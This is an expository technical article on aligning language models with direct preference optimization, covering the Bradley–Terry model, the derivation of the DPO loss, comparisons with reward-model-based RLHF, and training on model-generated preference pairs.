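# Aligning language models with few human preference labels: direct preference optimization and model-generated preference data

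## Preference labels, reward models and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training raises the model's probability of the picked answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers. Developers adopted DPO quickly, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Human comparisons take time and money to collect, so a family of methods supplements a small number of them with model-generated answers, labels, or both. Most of these methods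 change DPO's training data but not its loss function, so this section first explains RLHF and the DPO loss.

### What a preference label records

After pretraining, a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of ordinary text. In Lambert's example, such a model may well continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer instead. People, or nowadays often stronger models, write example answers to a set of prompts, and training continues with the same next-token objective, applied only to the answers. The result is called the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

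SFT trains a model to imitate example text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms, because both depart from the example. Comparisons between answers measure quality more directly, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

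A preference label records only which of two answers a person picked. For example, one Reddit post in Stiennon and colleagues' data comes from a 20-year-old who has a first date the next day and wants tips for a trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions the girl, the beach and what to bring. Another model's summary leaves out the girl but mentions cycling and being nervous. A person compares the two summaries and picks one. The post and its two summaries then form a preference pair, with the picked summary marked chosen and the other rejected.

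The label holds very little information. "Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternative, and Lambert notes that both answers may be correct, or both wrong. The label also doesn't usually record how much better the chosen answer was. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let their workers express a strength of preference, but they discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

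Labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and got 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, slightly above the 73% among researchers. Bai and colleagues let workers follow their own intuitions and got about 63% agreement with researchers, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken web links.

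### The Bradley–Terry model

With labels like these it makes sense to predict probabilities instead of verdicts. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

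where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

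The sigmoid is a testable assumption about how people choose. Bai and colleagues trained models to predict their workers' choices and plotted accuracy against the gap in predicted score. The results lay close to the sigmoid curve with helpfulness labels alone, but the predictions were slightly under-confident when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed. A more basic worry is that the model has one reward for everybody. A 60% preference for answer 1 could mean that every labeller is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree, and the fitted reward is the same in both cases. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) likewise criticise standard DPO for assuming uniform preferences, which can skew a model toward the majority.

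### The two-stage route

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model in the obvious way. In the first stage, developers take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train this reward model, r_φ, on the labelled pairs. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one (winner and loser), the loss on a pair is

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues collected labels for this stage on 33,000 prompts. To save effort they had people rank four to nine answers at a time, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of people whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and of people they had not 69.6% of the time. That is about as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

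In the second stage the language model itself, now the policy π, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to score higher. Reward alone would be a dangerous target, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it trained on. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model π_ref:

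maximize, on average over prompts and over answers y drawn from π: r_φ(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β determines how much the penalty increases with each unit of divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model has seen.

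The recipe works well enough that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But it is cumbersome, because PPO involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a further network that estimates future reward, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training.

### Deriving DPO

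Rafailov and colleagues started from the same penalized objective and asked what its exact solution looks like. Fix a prompt x and any reward function r. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β.

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since r/β = log exp(r/β). The expression becomes

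log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the quantity in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) repairs it, at the price of a separate term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. What remains is a true KL divergence, and its minimum is zero, which π attains only by matching the other distribution exactly. The optimal policy for reward r is therefore

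π_r(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies one answer's odds against another by e⁵, or about 148.

The formula is useless for direct computation, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

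r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, plus one awkward term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model only ever uses differences between two answers to the same prompt. So the awkward term cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

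Now put this difference into the reward model's loss, and let the policy under training, π_θ, stand where the optimal policy stood. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The DPO loss is an ordinary classification loss, and minimizing it requires neither a reward model nor newly written answers. The quantity β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], known as the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

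DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model have the same optimal policy, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. With a real network and a finite number of preference pairs, the two methods can produce different policies, and DPO may learn less from each label.

### One pair in numbers

A model's log-probability for a whole answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. Suppose that partway through training, with β = 0.1, one pair has these (invented) values, in natural logarithms:

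| | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Rejected answer | −38.0 | −41.0 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.50. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.50) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. At the start of training, the policy was identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios were zero, the predicted probability was 50%, and the loss was 0.69.

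The reference model makes the rejected answer about 55 times as likely as the chosen one (e⁴). The policy makes the chosen answer about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, so the odds have shifted by a factor of 148, as the formula for the optimal policy requires for a reward gap of 0.5. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is still only 62%. With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. To reach 92% at β = 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 5 to 25. A smaller β therefore constrains the policy less, because the policy has to move further from the reference model before the loss becomes small. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

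Direct preference optimization weights each pair's gradient by β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, here 0.38. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly and confidently therefore contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. If the policy's log-probabilities were −43.0 for the chosen answer and −44.0 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be −1 and −6, and the loss would again be 0.47, even though training would have made the chosen answer less likely. According to Lambert, both probabilities commonly fall in practice, the rejected one further, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear in no pair.

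### The data and yardsticks

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on two collections of human labels that later work often uses. Bai and colleagues collected the first, Anthropic HH (for helpful and harmless), from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. It has roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from "red-teaming", where workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Stiennon and colleagues collected the second, Reddit TL;DR, which has 64,832 comparisons by hired labellers between summaries of Reddit posts.

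On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. These experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and attributes DPO's continued use to its simplicity.

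*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers turn the ratings into pairs, typically by setting the top-rated answer against a lower-rated one. GPT-4's ratings match human preferences to a degree. A reward model trained on them alone predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, and 71.0% once Cui and colleagues mixed in human labels. But a method that needs only a small part of UltraFeedback has reduced the number of GPT-4 labels required, not human labels, even if its abstract refers to human ones. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes most of the popular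 datasets for DPO-style training as synthetic in this way.

The usual benchmark for the resulting models is AlpacaEval 2.0. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model, and it is known to favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing the baseline model's prompt. The baseline scores 50% by construction, but its win rate rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

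Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. This narrows the range of the baseline's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The method corrects only for length, so any other bias in the judge, such as a preference for lists or for prose like its own, still affects the score.

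## Why removing the reward model makes human labels the limit

Suppose a labeller prefers the summary of the beach-date post that mentions the girl to the one that leaves her out. A reward model trained on that label and thousands like it may learn that a good summary includes the reason the person is asking. It can then score summaries of posts that no labeller has read, and any that the policy writes later in training. Each score changes the policy during reinforcement learning, so a label collected once contributes to many updates.

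Plain DPO has no step like this. Its loss is a sum over the labelled pairs, and each term contains only the probabilities of that pair's two answers. Developers can use the same labels for either method, but in DPO each label provides training signal only for its own pair, so getting more signal requires labelling more pairs.

DPO can improve answers to prompts outside its training data because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Raising the probability of one good summary also changes what the model writes about other posts, usually for the better. But DPO trains only on the labelled pairs, so it gets no feedback when training makes other answers more likely. In RLHF, the policy would sample some of those answers and the reward model would score them.

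A reward model can't extend the use of a set of labels indefinitely, because it makes mistakes and reusing it spreads them. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. They also replaced the models in their labelling interface roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons on the newer models' answers, partly to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's answers changed. The two-stage route therefore needs new labels too, but each label covers many more answers.

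### What a label costs

The price of a comparison is hard to establish. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, put it at 5–10 minutes of expert labour and as much as $10–30, and credit two papers for these figures. Bai and colleagues' main account of their data collection mentions hourly pay on one platform and pay per task on another, but gives no price or duration for a comparison. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) discusses cost as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of feedback, but gives no dollar figure. The numbers are best treated as Lee and colleagues' own estimate.

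Estimates of 5–10 minutes and $10–30 per comparison look high for ordinary chat. A conversation in the Anthropic data typically contains about four comparisons, so each conversation would take 20–40 minutes to label. The dataset's roughly 162,000 comparisons would have cost between $1.6 million and $4.9 million. The labelling vendor Digital Divide Data gives a range from well under a dollar to several dollars for general comparisons, and substantially more for legal, medical or financial ones. A vendor's price guide is weak evidence, but it suggests that $10–30 fits expert labels better than everyday ones. Lambert puts the total cost of making good use of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

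Cheap labels may also be worse. Casper and colleagues point out that workers paid per example have a reason to hurry, and that such workers increasingly have chatbots do the work, so the labels no longer record a person's judgment.

All of this applies equally to both routes. The question is how good a policy the same labels buy.

### The same labels, different results

In theory the reward model shouldn't help, because it learns from the same labels as DPO and so holds no information about human preferences that the labels lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the data-processing inequality from information theory. Passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. The paper also proves that DPO and training with a reward model give the same result for any number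 of labels, as long as the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. If the objective includes a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent that optimum.

Experiments have repeatedly found the opposite. They usually compare offline training, which uses a fixed set of labelled pairs, with online training, in which the policy samples new answers and a model trained on the same labels picks the better one.

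Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this comparison at Google DeepMind with a simulated human, an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on human labels. They used it to relabel four datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Reddit summaries. They trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new answers. Both sides used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared-error loss. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, even though the offline policies had a wider search over training settings.

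Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO, using the same loss and the same human TL;DR labels for both. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those labels from the same SFT checkpoint, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the summary that the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The number of gradient steps and all other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. In another run, a round of online DPO further improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, although the reward model was trained only on labels that the policy had already trained on.

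The 10–12 point gap in win rate stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the labels. If reuse mattered mainly when labels are scarce, the gap should have widened. The gap also isn't enough to work out how many labels the reward model saved, since that depends on how steeply each method's win rate rises with more data.

Both groups then tested possible explanations for the gap. One is that online policies see a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Only the order of the data had changed, yet a large gap remained on three of the four datasets, though it mostly closed on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena. Offline training on pairs of better answers, generated by a finished, high-performing online policy, produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT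 model.

In a further experiment, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the data for online training by adding the prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely changed. This counts against the simplest version of the label-reuse argument, in which the reward model helps mainly by labeling prompts that people have not. The added prompts were for the same summarization task, so prompts of a new kind might have helped more. But this result suggests that the reward model is useful mostly because it can score new *answers*.

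The source of the labelled answers also matters. The human TL;DR labels compare summaries from a mixture of models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4o labels on the SFT model's summaries, online DPO starting from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO, because the reward model was only labelling the kind of summary that already had labels. The reward model became useful again one step later, when the policy had changed and was writing different summaries.

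### Judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, in many tasks, recognising a good answer takes a simpler function than writing one. A judge of summaries may need to check little more than whether the main point is there and nothing is made up, while a writer has to choose every word.

This matters even though the reward model and the policy are nearly the same network, because neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to find them. A few thousand labels may be enough to learn a decent reward model but far too few to determine a good policy. The second stage of RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labelled pairs but correspond to no simple reward function. The equivalence theorem still holds, but it describes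 exact optima over the whole set of functions, and training on limited data tends to favour the simpler ones.

Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do about as well as a large one. Reward models much smaller than the policy did pick the best of several summaries nearly as well as models of the policy's own size. The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing, which they tested in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which leaves hardly any writing to do, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. Then they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model would have to know the reference summary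 for each post, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement, but a further pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

These are good tests because the hypothesis could easily have failed either one. But they concern only one family of summarization tasks, and an argument by elimination depends on having considered every rival hypothesis.

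Tang and colleagues similarly found that preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70% when their implicit rewards were used to classify answers. The preference models had the advantage of reading both answers together. Online policies classified the original pairs with slightly under 50% accuracy, about chance, but produced better answers than the offline policies that classified them well. A lower DPO loss on the labelled pairs is therefore poor evidence that the answers have improved.

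### A sparse reward and a dense policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, turn the idea into a theorem by constructing a task small enough to analyse. An answer has two tokens, a and then b, and its reward is the sum of a part that depends on the first token and a part that depends on both:

r(a, b) = r₁(a) + r₂(a, b).

The model represents each token with d features, and the reward r₁ is sparse, meaning it depends on only k of them. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for many human preferences, where a few considerations determine the choice.

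A reward model sees the finished answer and only has to find the k features that matter. A policy must commit to the first token before the second exists, so it has to account for how well the answer is likely to continue. For the optimal policy, the quantity that determines the probability of the first token is

q(a) = r₁(a) + β log Σ_b π_ref(b | a) · exp(r₂(a, b)/β).

The second term is an average over the reference model's continuations, and it depends on what that model tends to write after a, which can involve all d features. Adding this dense term to the sparse first term gives a dense sum, so the policy has to estimate about d numbers where the reward model estimates k.

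Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap between the two answers of a pair. With n labels, and ignoring constants, they prove that

- the error of reward learning can be as low as k log d / n, and
- the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least d / n.

If d = 1,000 and k = 10, then k log d is 10 × 6.9 = 69. DPO therefore needs 1,000/69, or about 14, times as many labels for the same error. Reaching an error of 0.001, for example, takes a million labels with DPO and about 69,000 with a reward model.

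The factor of 14 depends on two demanding conditions. The lower bound for DPO holds only once n is around d² or larger, which here is roughly a million labels, far more than anyone short of labels has. The upper bound for reward learning requires an estimator that finds the best set of k features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. For a computationally efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only the square root of the bound, √(k log d / n). At a million labels that is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001, though the efficient method may do better than its guarantee.

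The factor also shrinks at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With d = 1,000, the factor is about 3.4 at 4.2% and about 1.9 at 7.5%.

The theorem is thus more useful for explaining how a reward model could need fewer labels than for estimating how many fewer. Shi and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a small experiment with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 labels about which answers were better or safer. The explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of labels fell. Swamy and colleagues found a constant gap instead, but they measured the quality of the written answers, whereas Shi and colleagues measured how well each model had learned the reward.

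### The implicit reward on new prompts and answers

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can score any answer to any prompt. In principle, a developer could use these scores to judge new answers, reusing the original human labels without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could label its own answers to make use of unlabelled prompts.

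That depends on how accurate the implicit reward is away from the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on the training dataset's held-out pairs, roughly a tie, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Its accuracy on those other datasets was higher by about 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

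They also varied the prompts and the answers separately, because datasets differ in many ways at once. To change the prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had Llama 3 8B write new answers. The explicit model was more accurate in both cases. Reusing labels involves both kinds of change, because the labels have to apply to prompts nobody labelled and to answers from a policy that has changed since the labels were collected.

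The consequences for training were larger than the three-point difference in accuracy suggests. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. They then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label the model's own answers. The win rate rose to 13.86% with the explicit reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward. The explicit reward model therefore produced more than three times as much further improvement, although both had learned from the same labels, which came from GPT-4 rather than people.

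Swamy and colleagues found the explicit reward model more accurate even on held-out pairs of the kind it had trained on, which fits their view that it has an easier function to learn. Lin and colleagues found a difference only after the data shifted. Different models and datasets may explain the disagreement. Explicit reward models can also lose accuracy after a shift, as in Tang and colleagues' online runs, where the preference model's accuracy fell steadily as the policy moved away from the labeled answers.

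### When DPO ties or wins

The evidence so far favours using a reward model, but it doesn't show that the two-stage route is better in general. Shi and colleagues analyse the case of unlimited labels and perfect optimization, where the outcome depends on whether each model is flexible enough for its task.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
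| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage route is at least as good, sometimes better | Depends on which learned reward is better |

DPO does better in the upper right because a reward model that cannot express what people want loses some of the information in the labels, and the policy then optimizes the wrong target. DPO avoids that loss by fitting the policy directly to the labels. In the lower left, the two-stage method learns the right reward and then finds the best available policy, while DPO finds the policy that best classifies the pairs, which may be a different one. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect their gap to close with unlimited labels, because enough comparisons would fully determine the policy and a reward model would add nothing.

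The most direct evidence against the label-reuse argument comes from the original DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues tested policies trained on Reddit summaries by having them summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. When each model always chose its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. Unlike DPO, PPO had also trained on additional Reddit prompts without labels, which a reward model makes possible. This reuse should have helped PPO, especially on unfamiliar text, but its win rates were 8 to 10 points lower than DPO's.

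This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that the explicit reward model was the better judge after much the same change from Reddit to news, because reinforcement learning can still fail to turn a good judge's scores into a good policy. Another explanation for DPO's early success over PPO, offered by Shi and colleagues, is that the reward model was weak, since it started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. A weak reward model can't fully explain the result, though. In a test on movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues also gave PPO the true reward, and DPO still achieved more reward for the same KL divergence. The remaining explanation is that PPO is difficult to run well. Swamy and colleagues avoid this problem by using DPO's loss on both sides of the comparison, so their experiments are a cleaner test of what the reward model contributes.

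*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model also does not favour the rejected answer too strongly. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 shifts the log-odds by only 5, so if the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected answer by 6, the optimal policy still favours it by 1. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. But the algebra behind DPO never requires the policy to prefer the chosen answer, and with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods produce this same policy. The condition is more useful as a warning that, with either method, training can reduce the loss on a pair and still leave the model more likely to write the worse answer.

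Results showing that DPO and training with a separate reward model tie given unlimited data offer little guidance when there are only a few thousand labels. Each method aims for the best policy under the reward it has learned, whether explicit or implicit. Shi and colleagues' analysis therefore suggests comparing how accurately the two rewards judge the policy's new answers, and considering whether training can use the better one. A reward model is likely to be more accurate when quality is easy to recognise and hard to produce, and when the labelled answers came from other models. It may not be when it is small or poorly trained, or when judging requires as much knowledge as writing. Developers can check by comparing both on freshly labelled pairs of the policy's answers. If the reward model is more accurate, they can keep DPO's simple loss and use the reward model only to choose the pairs,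 as Swamy and colleagues did and as statistical rejection sampling does in a different way.

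## Sampling new answer pairs from the model itself

The simplest way to combine a reward model with DPO is to have the policy answer each prompt several times and let the reward model decide which answers to pair. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, described this procedure for human preferences in May 2023, the month in which Rafailov and colleagues published DPO. In general form it runs as follows:

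1. Collect prompts. They need neither labels nor example answers.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Have a judge score or compare the answers. The judge is either a reward model or an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to say which answer is better.
4. Form one or more pairs per prompt, marking the answer the judge prefers as chosen.
5. Train the SFT model on the pairs, with DPO or a similar loss.
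6. If desired, return to step 2 with the newly trained model.

The judge in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments was an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The policy, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight summaries of each post. The judge compared them in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons and yields seven pairs. With about 117,000 training posts, that comes to roughly 820,000 pairs, or 13 for every human label. Their loss differs from DPO's:

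max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x).

The first term falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a margin δ. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps raising the probability of a reference answer y_ref, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model. The first four steps don't depend on this choice of loss, and later work mostly uses DPO instead.

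The judge rated the SFT model's summaries above the human-written ones 45% of the time before this training and 86% afterwards. Training with the same loss directly on the human pairs reached 83%, although the summaries in that run kept getting longer and Zhao and colleagues had to use the judge to decide when to stop. The three-point difference is weak evidence that training on sampled pairs works better, because the same judge had labelled those pairs. In a more independent test, crowdworkers compared four summaries of each of 100 posts. They picked the new model's as the best 73% of the time, the human-written one 13% and the SFT model's 5%, but none of the four came from the model trained directly on human pairs.

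### Whose answers

Zhao and colleagues sampled answers once, before training. Developers can then generate and judge all the answers in parallel, and the judge doesn't take up memory during training. But as the policy moves away from the SFT model, the pairs become less like the answers it currently produces.

Iterative DPO repeats the procedure for a few rounds, using the latest policy to generate the answers each time. Online DPO generates new answers for every training batch. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an LLM judge to choose the preferred answer in each pair, so they didn't need to train a reward model.

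Developers can also take answers from other models, as UltraFeedback does. These off-policy answers are convenient because large collections already exist, but they may not cover the answers that the model being trained would give. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves an answer's probability unchanged if that answer can't occur in the data. Their theorem assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the probabilities of the missing answers change too, but without feedback on those answers.

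Suppose the policy opens many of its summaries with an apology for the length of the post. Some of its samples will have the apology and some won't, so a judge can discourage it by preferring the samples without it. Pairs written by other models may never contain the apology, in which case DPO has no direct way to correct it. However, if the policy never writes a good summary, its samples won't give DPO one to learn from.

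Early work, such as *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), favored using the model's own answers. A recent experiment in *CROCO*, by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), supports the same conclusion. They trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, sampling 64 answers per prompt and using a reward model to form the pairs. They trained on each language separately and on all of them together, which gives 14 results. With EuroLLM's own answers, average benchmark scores rose in 10 of the 14, by up to 3.6 points. With answers from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and several scores fell.

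Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the answers' source from that of their quality, though they conclude that only the source matters here. Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, and they sampled it at a temperature of 0.1 rather than 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0.1 a model mostly repeats itself, so even 64 samples may give the judge little to choose between. The difference is also small. On a simple average across the seven languages, joint training gained about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 with Aya's.

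Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found larger differences, which did not always go in the same direction. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's existing answers or the model's own. The same reward model labelled every pair, so only the answers differed. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

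| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, other models' answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' answers, then other models' again | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' answers, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama did better with its own answers every time, and two rounds of them raised it to 44.5%. Phi-2 did better with other models' answers. Zephyr needed other models' answers first and its own afterwards. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into a stage that needs diverse answers and a later stage that needs good ones. The coverage argument leads to much the same result without assuming stages. Llama 3 Instruct had already been through preference training, so its samples probably included answers worth reinforcing, whereas an SFT model with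 an 8% win rate produces few such answers. It therefore seems better to train a weak SFT model on existing pairs for one round before sampling from it.

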